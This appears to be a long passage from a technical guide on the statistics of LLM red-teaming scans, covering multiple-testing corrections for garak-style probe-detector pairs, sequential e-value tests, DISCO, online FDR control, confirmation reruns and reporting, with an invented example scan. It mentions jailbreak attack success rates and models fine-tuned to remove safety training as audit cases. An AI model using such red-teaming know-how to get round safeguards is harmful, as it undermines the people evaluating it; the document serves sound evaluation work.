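Researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian approach settles which corrections are needed. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that it can distinguish relevant adjustments from irrelevant ones, while methods based on error rates cannot. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* replies that, under either approach, the choice depends on the study's purpose and the consequences of each kind of mistake. The rules for Bayesian analyses in drug trials are a sensible model for a scan that can block a release. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* says regulators may accept a Bayesian adjustment if researchers specify it in advance and show that its error rates are adequate.

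A practical compromise is to use the two-level tests to decide which weaknesses to list and the multilevel model to estimate how serious each one is. Pooling does not remove detector errors, because the family average includes them too.

### Minimum and tiered grades in garak

garak summarises groups of probes without a test. As with its grades, a group's score in the report is by default the lowest score of its members. Users can choose the mean or median instead, but garak's documentation advises against both.

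The more tests a group contains, the lower its lowest pass rate tends to be, even if the model is sound. The table assumes that every probe-detector pair has 200 independent outputs and a true pass rate of 98%, with detector errors causing all the failures.

| Number of sound pairs | Average lowest pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 96.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% |
| 300 | 94.6% |

In the invented scan, a pair with a real weakness has an average pass rate of 93.6%, only one percentage point below the lowest rate expected among 300 sound pairs. That expected minimum drops further with smaller samples, to about 88% with 30 outputs per pair.

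garak can also reduce a whole scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes the calculation. Each pair first gets the lower of its grades for pass rate and Z-score. garak then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers of probes, and combines the tiers with twice as much weight on the first. It leaves out all lower tiers.

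The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so low grades count heavily. Nine grades of 5 and one of 1 have an ordinary mean of 4.6 and a harmonic mean of 3.6. With 99 grades of 5 and one of 1, the harmonic mean rises to 4.8. As the number of tests grows, the tiered score can hide an isolated weakness, while the minimum becomes more likely to indicate a weakness that does not exist.

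The garak documentation says that relying on the tiered score instead of the full report is a security risk. It also says that scores should be compared only between scans with the same garak version and configuration, and that scores are expected to get worse as new versions appear. The same restriction makes sense for minimum scores, because two scans with different numbers of probe-detector pairs can give different minimums for the same model.

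## Scanners that adapt, stop early or run again

The corrections described so far suit a scan that runs once, with probes and sample sizes the tester fixed in advance. But some scanners write new probes based on the target's answers, some stop as soon as an attack succeeds, and many companies scan every new build of their software. All three practices give sound pairs extra chances to produce a finding, and a correction for 300 tests does not account for them.

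### Checking results as they arrive

Suppose a tester runs a probe in batches, calculates a p-value after each batch, and reports a finding the first time the p-value is 0.05 or less. Medical researchers face the same temptation, because patients' results arrive over months or years. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of a false alarm when two treatments are in fact equally good:

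| Number of checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 100% |

These figures are for two-sided tests on data that follow a bell curve. The effect is somewhat smaller for hit counts, which are whole numbers. In the invented scan, checking each pair after every 40 outputs raises a sound pair's chance of a false finding from 4.9% to about 10%, so the scan produces about 27 false findings instead of 13.

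A tester who plans the number of checks can use a stricter threshold at each one. McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Stopping at the first success also distorts the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a scanner sends up to 200 prompts to a sound pair, using a detector with a 2% false-positive rate. It stops at the first false hit and divides one hit by the number of outputs so far. The reported ASR will average 8%, four times the false-positive rate, because early hits produce very high rates, such as 50% for a hit on the second output. Such a run can still support an existence claim if a person confirms the failure, but the scan report should not give a rate for it.

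### Scanning every build

The next table shows how many false findings the invented scan would produce in a year if the model never changed and every run drew fresh answers.

| Rule | One scan | Monthly for a year | Nightly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (8 hits) | 13 | 160 | 4,900 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (11 hits) | 0.7 | 8 | 250 |
| Bonferroni (14 hits) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 6 |

Without a correction, the nightly scan would flag each fault-free pair about 18 times a year. An engineer who searched the archive for any particular pair would almost certainly find a night when the scan flagged it.

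Even with a 5% error limit on each scan, false alarms accumulate over the year. If a model is sound on every pair, a procedure that holds the false discovery rate (FDR) or the family-wise error rate (FWER) at 5% can still raise a false alarm in one scan in 20. That allows, on average, 0.6 false alarms a year from monthly scans and 18 from nightly ones.

### Testing new probes on fresh answers

An adaptive scanner keeps the probes that seem to work and rewrites the others. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an attack on a sound model, with 200 outputs each. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one reaches eight hits is about 63%. The report may show only the version with the most hits, with a p-value that doesn't account for the other 19.

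Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The tester lets the scanner search freely with part of the budget, then freezes the chosen probes, their detectors and the null hypotheses, and uses the rest of the budget to test them on new outputs. The search results don't count as evidence, so it doesn't matter how many versions the scanner tried or why it stopped.

The correction then needs to cover only the frozen probes. If the scanner tries 300 ideas and freezes ten, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005. A frozen probe with 200 new outputs needs 11 hits instead of 14, and the power to detect a 5% failure rate rises from about 40% to 74%. However, the search uses part of the budget and may miss real weaknesses.

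New answers to the old prompts are enough to support a claim about those exact prompts. A claim about a kind of request needs new prompts too, because the scanner may have picked the old ones because of quirks that reworded versions would not share. The second part can also be used only once. If a probe fails the test and the scanner rewrites it, the new version needs fresh outputs and counts as another test.

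### Evidence as a bet

With splitting, the tester must still choose the size of the final test in advance. E-values let the tester keep looking at the results and stop at any time. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large sum is evidence against the hypothesis.

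In the invented scan, a sound pair has a 2% chance of a hit on each output, and a pair with a 5% failure rate has a 6.4% chance. The gambler can multiply the money by the ratio of these probabilities:

- after a hit, by 0.064/0.02 = 3.2
- after any other output, by 0.936/0.98 = 0.955

The bet is fair for a sound pair, because 0.02 × 3.2 + 0.98 × 0.955 ≈ 1. Each new output multiplies the money by a factor. Unlike p-values, these factors can be multiplied together, because each averages one whatever happened before, and so their product also averages one.

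The table follows one pair through four batches of 40 outputs.

| Batch | Hits | Multiplier for the batch | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.79 | $1.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.99 | $10.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.53 | $5.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.99 | $34.19 |

The tester can report this pair at the 5% level after the fourth batch because the money has passed $20. If the null hypothesis is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the tester looks. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars to α.

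This freedom reduces power. If the tester checks after every 40 outputs, up to a maximum of 200, a sound pair reaches $20 about 1.6% of the time and a weak pair about 80% of the time. A single binomial test on all 200 outputs has 95% power. The binomial test is better if the tester knows the sample size in advance and will look only once.

The bets must also be fair in practice. If the detector marks 3% of harmless outputs instead of the assumed 2%, the money grows by about 2% per output on average even for a sound pair. Bets on five answers to one prompt can also be unfair, because after one false hit, another has more than a 2% chance. The tester can average the five multipliers for each prompt and then multiply these averages across prompts. *False discovery rate control with e-values* explains that averaging e-values is valid even when they are dependent.

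### Choosing the next probe from the last answer

A bet stays fair if the gambler places it before seeing the output, even if earlier outputs determined the prompt. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for audits that search for weak spots. Its null hypothesis is that the system meets a target accuracy in every subgroup above a minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in the experiments. The auditor repeatedly picks a suspicious subgroup, places a bet and checks one answer.

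One experiment used a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human labels was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weakest categories most often. In a separate experiment with simulated faults, an auditor given the weak subgroup in advance could reach a conclusion after 15 to 25 answers.

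An auditor who bets while still learning where the fault is may lose most of the starting dollar before finding it. The most powerful method that Zhou and colleagues tested splits the dollar among bets that begin at different times, so some money is left when the auditor finds the fault.

A successful bet shows that at least one subgroup is weak, but not which one. Concluding that no subgroup is weak requires more care. In the same experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed faulty systems because they rarely sampled the faulty subgroup.

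### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* turns Benjamini-Hochberg into a procedure for e-values, called e-BH. For m tests and an FDR limit of α:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which k × (k-th largest e-value)/m is at least 1/α.
3. Report the k pairs with the largest e-values.

Suppose five of ten pairs have e-values of 310, 95, 70, 48 and 12, and the other five have e-values below 1. At a 5% limit, the result in step 2 has to reach 20. The first five results are 31, 19, 21, 19.2 and 6, so k is 3. The second pair is a finding even though its result is only 19.

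e-BH controls the FDR however the e-values are related. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) goes through the short proof. If the procedure reports R pairs, each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR), which means that 1/R is at most α × e/m. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so

false share ≤ (α/m) × sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses

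Each of those m₀ e-values has an expected value of at most one, so the expected false share is at most α × m₀/m. The bound holds however the e-values depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

In the invented scan, 12 hits in 200 outputs give an e-value of about 205, and 13 hits give about 686. With 300 tests and a 5% limit, e-BH requires k times the k-th largest e-value to reach 6,000. A cutoff of 12 hits would need 30 pairs at or above it, but there are only about 19. A cutoff of 13 needs nine pairs, and there are about 16, so e-BH uses that cutoff and finds about 16 of the 30 weaknesses, the same as Benjamini-Yekutieli. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg finds 22, so e-BH is a poor choice for a fixed scan whose correlations are mostly positive.

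A tester may also want to stop the whole scan based on its results, for instance after ten findings. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that this can break the guarantee, because one pair's results may carry information about another pair's future results. The guarantee holds if each output depends on the past only through its prompt. A fixed model that answers every prompt in a new conversation meets this condition, but a model that remembers earlier sessions may not.

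### DISCO: agents that look for patterns

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied these ideas to agents that invent their own hypotheses. Each agent has a limited number of queries and must list patterns in a target model's behaviour. The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Word Count | Dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English |
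| Hedging | Topics on which the model answers without hedging words |
| Cats | Prompts that lead an image model to favour certain coat colours |
| Handedness | Activities for which an image model mostly draws right-handed people |
| Symmetry | Half-drawn patterns that an image model can or cannot mirror |

Five of the methods relied on an agent's judgement instead of a test. One consisted of asking the target about its own behaviour. The most adaptive, the "investigator agent", kept a research log and used it to choose further queries. Roughly 40% or more of the patterns that these methods reported were false. For example, one false claim was that an image model failed on more than 10% of intricate patterns, but the model passed 99 of 100 new trials.

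Madras and colleagues then combined each method with sample splitting and e-BH. For each pattern, they converted the p-value from the second half of the queries to an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and 0.001 becomes 15.8. This is the correction that brought the FDR down to around its 10% target but cost 36% of the true discoveries.

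Some of that loss comes from having to set the number of tests, m, in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an agent can test at most 30 hypotheses, so e-BH has to use m = 30. If the agent tests only 12, every e-value must be 2.5 times as large as it would need to be with m = 12. The tester cannot switch to 12 afterwards, because the agent's results may have influenced how many hypotheses it tried, and the proof of e-BH treats m as fixed.

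DISCO, which stands for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes, limits that influence:

1. A selector agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. It sees how often the scan has tested each hypothesis and a rough band for its e-value, but none of the target's answers.
2. A separate agent writes a batch of new prompts, and the target answers them.
3. A statistical test, fixed before the first batch for that hypothesis, gives a p-value.
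4. DISCO converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total. It freezes the hypothesis if the total reaches 50 or after three batches, and abandons it if the total falls below 0.99.
5. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with m equal to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

The proof makes four assumptions. The freezing limits are fixed in advance, the selector sees only the bands, the p-values of true null hypotheses have a known distribution, and each answer depends on the past only through its prompt. (Some DISCO runs let the selector see exact e-values, in return for a weaker bound.)

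The table gives the average number of reported patterns that held up in new trials, with the estimated FDR in brackets.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Adaptive e-BH with m set in advance | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Report any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

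DISCO found more true patterns than the investigator agent, even when the agent used no correction. It found over 60% more than the method in the third row, which is the fairest comparison because it uses a similar adaptive search. The method in the last row tests each hypothesis at the 10% level without correcting for the number of hypotheses. It did about as well as DISCO but has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the limit in a separate simulation where real patterns were rare.

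DISCO's own overall limit is 12% to 14% rather than 10%, because the 10% guarantee fails if a false hypothesis reaches the freezing level of 50. The bound on that risk, which is added to the 10%, averaged about 4% for text tasks and 2% for image tasks.

The results were also uneven. On Symmetry, DISCO found only about one true pattern per run, compared with 2.3 for the uncorrected investigator agent. On Handedness, four of the five judgement-based methods had estimated FDRs of 17% or more even with e-BH. The highest estimate was 29%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 42%, which excludes the 10% target. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were too poorly worded to test properly.

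Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the experiments tested each reported pattern again. The same kind of agent wrote about 100 new prompts per pattern, and the FDR was estimated from the p-values of these new tests with the Storey estimator. A grading mistake that recurs in the new trials would make a false pattern look true. The tasks are also mostly harmless and involve things that are easy to count, such as recipes and cat pictures. DISCO has no published results on a safety scan, which looks for rare failures with detectors that often make mistakes.

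### A budget for a stream of tests

Online FDR control is for tests that arrive one after another, with no fixed end. The tester must decide whether each p-value counts as a discovery before seeing the next. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes a tester who starts with an error budget, uses some of it on every test, and regains some with every discovery.

LORD++ is one such method, and *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) calls it the online analogue of Benjamini-Hochberg. It tests the t-th hypothesis at the level

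αₜ = w₀γₜ + (α − w₀)γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + α × [γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …]

Here α is the FDR limit, w₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the earlier discoveries. The weights γ add up to one and determine how quickly the method spends each part of the budget. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that the weights can be spread over the maximum number of tests if the tester knows it.

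A monthly scan of 300 pairs makes 3,600 tests a year. With equal weights, a 5% limit and a starting budget of 2.5%, the first test has a level of 0.025/3,600, or about 0.000007, and a pair needs 16 hits to count as a finding. After 20 findings, the level is 0.00028 and 13 hits are enough. The method in *SAFFRON* (2018) also estimates how much of the budget went to true null hypotheses, which gives it more power when there are many strong effects.

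Testers can misuse this system when they repeat scans, because an unfixed weakness will produce a new discovery every month and each discovery loosens the significance level for all the other pairs. The tester should list a known weakness once and leave it out of the stream until it is fixed. The guarantees also depend on how the p-values are related, and scans that reuse the same prompts and detectors give related results.

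For a nightly scan of the same 300 pairs, the tester can instead carry each pair's money over from one night to the next. To keep the FWER at 5% for the whole year, the tester flags a pair only if its money reaches 300/0.05, or $6,000. But a sound pair typically falls to about one cent after one night, so a pair that developed a weakness in June would have almost nothing left to bet. To avoid this, the tester can split each pair's dollar into 365 equal bets and start one each night. A bet that starts when the weakness appears then has to grow about 2.2 million-fold to reach $6,000. A pair with a 5% failure rate multiplies its money by about 540 on a typical night, so it would usually take about three nights to detect.

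A company may only want to know whether a new build behaves differently from an approved one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a betting test for this question in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Both versions answer the same prompts, a scoring program rates each answer, and a small neural network learns from past scores how to bet on the next ones. The tester can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger an alarm.

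Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared the original models with themselves, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each of those checks had only 24 repetitions, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm. The evidence for the false-alarm limit therefore comes mainly from the proof.

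## Confirming flagged findings and estimating how many are false

Testing the invented scan at the 5% level with no correction flags about 42 of the 300 pairs. On average, 28.4 of them have a real weakness and 13.3 do not. To tell them apart, a tester can retest the flagged pairs on new outputs and have someone read what the detector marked.

### Running the flagged pairs again

A confirmation run for a finished scan goes as follows:

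1. Freeze the list of flagged pairs, along with the detector, the null hypothesis and the number of outputs for each.
2. Run each flagged probe again, with new prompts of the same kind if possible and otherwise with new answers to the old prompts.
3. Have a person read a few randomly chosen hits from every flagged pair.
4. Calculate p-values from the new outputs alone, correct them for the number of flagged pairs, and report the pairs that pass.
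5. Take the failure rates from the new outputs too, and estimate how many of the flagged pairs were false.

Retesting 42 pairs with 200 new outputs each adds 8,400 outputs, or 14%, to the original 60,000. A sound pair that reached eight hits by luck has a 4.9% chance of doing so again, while a weak pair has a 95% chance. The table compares this with using all the outputs in one scan.

| Procedure, at 5% | Total outputs | Hits needed | Real findings (of 30) | False findings |
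|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan, no correction | 60,000 | 8 | 28 | 13 |
| One scan, Benjamini-Hochberg | 60,000 | 11 | 22 | 0.7 |
| One larger scan, Benjamini-Hochberg | 68,400 | 12 (of 228) | 24 | 0.6 |
| Scan and rerun, no correction | 68,400 | 8, then 8 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Scan and rerun, Benjamini-Hochberg on the rerun | 68,400 | 8, then 9 | 25 | 0.3 |
| Scan and rerun, Bonferroni on the rerun | 68,400 | 8, then 12 | 18 | 0.01 |

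Rerunning works better than a single corrected scan of the same total size because the extra outputs go only to pairs that might be weak. The fourth row, which looks best, doesn't guarantee a low chance of false findings. If the model were sound on all 300 pairs, about 15 would reach the rerun, and the chance that at least one was falsely confirmed as weak would be 52%. Correcting the rerun's p-values lowers that chance to 5% or less. As with sample splitting, the correction only has to cover the 42 flagged pairs.

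A pair can fail the rerun and still have a real weakness. When eight hits are needed both times, about 14 pairs fail the rerun, including one or two with a real weakness. "Not confirmed" is therefore a more accurate label than "false" for the pairs that fail.

### What a rerun cannot fix

If the detector's mistakes depend on the prompt, generating new answers to the same prompts repeats them. Suppose the detector always flags all five harmless answers to 2% of prompts and never flags harmless answers to the other 98%. Its false-positive rate is still 2%, but any sound pair with at least two such prompts gets ten or more hits, and the first scan produces about 51 false findings. Rerunning the same prompts confirms all 51. Using 40 new prompts with five answers each confirms about ten, and using 200 new prompts with one answer each confirms two or three.

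New prompts do not help if the detector misreads the model's usual way of answering. In the earlier example where half the sound pairs had a false-positive rate of 3%, about nine of the 34 false findings would pass an eight-hit rerun. In the extreme case, a model repeats the forbidden word in every refusal, so a keyword detector marks all 200 answers in both the original scan and the rerun. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case in *Agentic Security*. In their own testing, their software reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

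Reading a few answers quickly reveals this. In the invented scan, about 70% of the hits in a weak pair are real failures, so three randomly chosen hits will all be false only 2.6% of the time. In a sound pair, all three will always be false. Reading three hits from each of 42 pairs means reading 126 answers, which takes perhaps an afternoon. Because the null hypothesis here is a failure rate of zero, reading settles nearly every case and takes less work than a rerun. A rerun is still necessary to show that a rate exceeds some tolerance.

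The reader should draw hits pair by pair. Of the flagged pairs, 32% are false, but about 46% of the hits in flagged pairs are false, because weak pairs also contain false hits. Over the whole scan, 82% of hits are false. A report that confuses these figures can make the list of flagged pairs look much better or worse than it is.

A second detector can take over some of the reading if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Noumi and colleagues calculate the share of hits that are real as

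real share = π × η / [π × η + (1 − π) × φ]

where π is the share of attempts that really succeed, η is the detector's sensitivity and φ is its false-positive rate. With π at 5%, η at 90% and φ at 30%, only 14% of hits are real, so about six in seven are false. They assumed these rates for illustration. Passing the hits to a second judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% raises the real share to 57%, provided that the judges err independently. Two differently worded instructions to the same model may not achieve that, and a judge that copies all the first detector's mistakes adds nothing.

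In the rerun, the tester should separately count answers that the scorer could not evaluate, for instance because the provider blocked them. Noumi and colleagues found that testing software often records these attempts as failed attacks, but some of the answers may be the most serious failures. The rerun should also include harmless versions of the flagged prompts. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), an audit of tools that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, found that 7 of 19 cases also gave a positive result on a matched harmless control.

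### Why the first rates are too high

A weak pair in the invented scan averages 12.8 hits. If the report lists only pairs with 14 or more, a weak pair is listed only when its count is above its average by chance. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* distinguishes the bias caused by a strict threshold from the bias caused by ranking many results and looking at the top.

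The next table gives the averages for the weak pairs included in the list. The true failure rate is 5%. The last column includes the Rogan-Gladen correction for detector errors.

| Source of the rate | Average ASR | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First scan, 8 hits needed | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| First scan, 11 hits needed | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| First scan, 14 hits needed | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Rerun of every flagged pair | 6.4% | 5.0% |

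A stricter correction makes the exaggeration larger. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging, and *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains that when a test has less power, a result has to overshoot the true effect by more to become significant. Sound pairs on the list are exaggerated even more. With a cutoff of eight hits, they average 8.6 hits in the first scan, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%, and four in the rerun.

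Ranking pairs by hit count also inflates the top result. The highest count among the 30 weak pairs averages about 20 hits, or an ASR of 10%, even though each has a true hit rate of 6.4%. If engineers change something in response to that result and scan again, that pair's ASR will probably fall to around 6% even if the change did nothing.

Inflated rates can also lead testers to make the confirmation run too small. *The projack* discusses ten genetic markers for psoriasis, picked from 480,000, that all had weaker effects in a larger replication. It warns that researchers who believe the first estimates will plan replications that are too small, and may then wrongly declare an effect "not replicated". Similarly, a tester who takes the 8.1% in the table at face value would calculate that 67 outputs per pair give an 80% chance of confirming a weakness. The real chance is 63%, so more than a third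 of the real weaknesses would go unconfirmed.

The published rate should therefore come from the rerun alone, because averaging the two runs keeps half the excess. The rerun's rates are still slightly high if the report includes only the pairs that passed it. When a pair needs nine hits to pass, the weak pairs that pass average 6.7% instead of 6.4%. Publishing the rerun result for every flagged pair, whether or not it passed, removes that bias.

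### The Storey estimator

A tester can also estimate the number of sound pairs from the p-values, without knowing which pairs they are. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) explains the reasoning. Real effects tend to give small p-values, so nearly all the large ones come from true null hypotheses. If the p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half of them lie above 0.5, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 gives roughly the number of true nulls.

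Chen, Doerge and Heyse (2014), in *Multiple testing with discrete data*, give the estimator in this form:

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ) × m]

Here π̂₀ is the estimated share of true null hypotheses, m is the number of tests and λ is a cutoff between 0 and 1, often 0.5. The tester replaces any estimate above 1 with 1.

The true share in the invented scan is 0.9. If its p-values could take any value, about 135 would be above 0.5, and the estimate would be 136/150, or 0.91. But hit counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. Four hits give 0.569 and five give 0.371, so every sound pair with four hits or fewer has a p-value above 0.5. That is 63% of sound pairs instead of half. The scan has about 170 such pairs, so the estimate is 171/150, or 1.14. Capped at 1, the estimate implies that the model has no weaknesses.

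Choosing λ from the p-values that can occur fixes this. With λ set to 0.5685, the exact p-value for four hits, the estimator counts only pairs with three hits or fewer. There are about 117, so the estimate is (117 + 1)/((1 − 0.5685) × 300), or 0.91. Chen and colleagues choose a suitable λ for each test and average the results over a range of cutoffs. In their example with binomial tests, the ordinary estimator gave 1 and theirs gave 0.82, when the true share was 0.8.

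This does not fix the estimate in a very small scan. With five outputs per pair, 72% of the weak pairs have no hits and look the same as sound ones, so even the corrected estimate is about 0.98. In the full scan, the estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points, or 19 pairs, which is too large to tell a model with 30 weaknesses from one with very few. Raising λ would remove more weak pairs from the count, but it would also leave fewer p-values to count and so increase the standard error.

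The estimate leads to an expected false share for any cutoff. *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* gives the formula, which Storey and Tibshirani proposed:

false share ≈ m × π̂₀ × p-value at the cutoff / number of findings

For eight hits, the estimated share of false findings is 300 × 0.91 × 0.049/42, or 32%, which is correct. Setting π̂₀ to 1 would have given 35%. Estimating π₀ makes little difference when most pairs are sound.

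Madras and colleagues apply the same idea to confirmation runs, where it estimates the false share of the list directly. They also handle whole-number counts differently, counting a result that straddles the cutoff as a fraction. In the invented scan, a pair with four hits counts as 0.35 of a pair. Suppose six of the 42 flagged pairs have three hits or fewer in the rerun and two have exactly four. The total above 0.5 is then 6 + (2 × 0.35) = 6.7, so the estimated false share is 6.7/(0.5 × 42), or 32%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points.

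Their simpler alternative counts every pair with a rerun p-value above 0.05 as false, which gives 34% here, nearly the same. With only 67 outputs per rerun, the simple count rises to 56% because so many real weaknesses also get p-values above 0.05. The Storey version gives 39% at that sample size.

Both versions rely on the assumed detector error rate. If the detector marks 3% of harmless outputs and the tester assumes 2%, the sound pairs have too few large p-values. The corrected estimator then puts the share of sound pairs in the first scan at 0.31 instead of 0.9. The estimated false share of the eight-hit list is about 5%, but the true share is 70%. The tester could not detect this error from the p-values, so someone still has to read the hits.

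### How many reported vulnerabilities are noise?

No published study appears to measure the false discovery rate of ordinary scanner reports. Such a study would have people read the outputs behind each pair that a scanner lists as a vulnerability, and count the pairs that show no real vulnerability. The available studies measure related things.

Most of these studies measure detector error on single answers. Erez and colleagues come closest to a scanner audit. They found that garak's default detectors were 72% accurate, a figure that largely excludes chance variation in the models' answers because the models ran at temperature zero. But accuracy per answer does not measure how many rows of a report are false. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that judges based on GPT-4 overstate attack success by 27% on average compared with human reading. Nguyen and colleagues judged whole requests,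 with 100 answers each, but this is still not a count of false rows in a report.

Other studies measured how much results change when an attack is repeated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between two independent runs of the same attack on 100 harmful requests. With the attack's 74% success rate, that correlation implies that about 15 in 100 requests would change result between runs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and got success rates from 16 percentage points below the originals to 20 above, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The rebuilt attacks did about as well overall, so the published rates show no clear winner's curse, although better retry routines in some rebuilt versions could have hidden one. Neither comparison can detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

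*OpenAnt* (2026) reports triage figures for a different kind of scanner, a tool that uses language models to look for flaws in program code. The tool flagged 376 possible flaws, and a simulated attacker rejected 186 of them. Automatic tests then reproduced 144 of the remaining 190, failed to reproduce 13 and gave no clear answer for 33. If every rejection was correct, between 49% and 62% of the original flags were false, depending on how many of the 46 unreproduced flaws are real. Neither this range nor the 40% to 95% that Madras and colleagues found for uncorrected agents applies to a scan with fixed probes and detectors.

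What a tester can do is calculate the false share under stated assumptions. If w is the share of pairs with a real weakness and a is the chance that a sound pair gets onto the list,

false share ≈ (1 − w) × a / [(1 − w) × a + w × power]

The table applies this to pairs like those in the invented scan, with 200 independent outputs and a 5% failure rate in the weak pairs. The hit cutoffs stay the same, as if the tester always believed the false-positive rate was 2%.

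| True false-positive rate | Pairs with a real weakness | Any hit | 8 hits | 11 hits | 14 hits | 8 hits, then 8 in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 99% | 84% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 2% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | 11% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 1% | 99% | 96% | 82% | 33% | 87% |
| 3% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 29% | 4% | 38% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 13% |
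| 4% | 1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 80% | 97% |
| 4% | 10% | 90% | 83% | 63% | 26% | 73% |
| 4% | 30% | 70% | 56% | 31% | 9% | 42% |

garak's rule that any hit means FAIL corresponds to the third column, where at least 70% of the listed pairs are false in every row. For the other rules, an error of one or two percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate can turn a mostly correct list into a mostly false one. The safest models have the worst lists, because they have few real weaknesses to put on them.

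Human reading remains practical even in the worst case, where the false-positive rate is 4% and only 1% of pairs have real weaknesses. The eight-hit list then has about 166 entries, three of them real. A reader who checks three hits from each entry would read about 500 answers and have about a 90% chance of identifying each real weakness on the list.

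## Stating error rates in an evaluation report

Suppose one run of the invented scan flags 41 pairs for having eight or more hits, and 28 of them have a real weakness while 13 do not. If the tester reports "41 vulnerabilities found", readers cannot estimate that split, because they don't know how many pairs the scan tested or how often the detector is wrong. If the scan had tested 3,000 pairs, about 147 would have had eight or more hits by chance alone, and 41 would be surprisingly few.

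### A one-page report on the invented scan

The table shows a proper report of the same run, written after a second run on new prompts. The left column can serve as a checklist for other scans.

| Item | Entry for the invented scan |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | On prompts of this kind, the model produces more hits than the detector's mistakes explain |
| Model | Model A, version 2.1, through the supplier's API; no system prompt; temperature 0.7 |
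| Scanner | Scanner B, version 1.4; configuration file in the appendix |
| Pairs run | 300, fixed in advance; the appendix gives the hits and scored outputs for every pair, including those that passed |
| Outputs per pair | First run: 40 prompts, five generations each. Second run: 200 new prompts, one generation each |
| Detector false-positive rate | 2.0% (200 hits in 10,000 harmless answers from this model; 95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%) |
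| Detector sensitivity | 90% (90 of 100 hand-labelled failures; 95% interval 82% to 95%) |
| First run | 41 pairs had eight or more hits |
| Test and correction | Exact binomial test on the second run against a rate of 2.3%; Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% over the 41 pairs, which required ten hits |
| Human check | One person read three hits from each of the 41 pairs |
| Confirmed weaknesses | 23 pairs, each with its failure rate and 95% interval from the second run |
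| Single failures | Four more pairs in which the reader found a real failure but the second run had fewer than ten hits |
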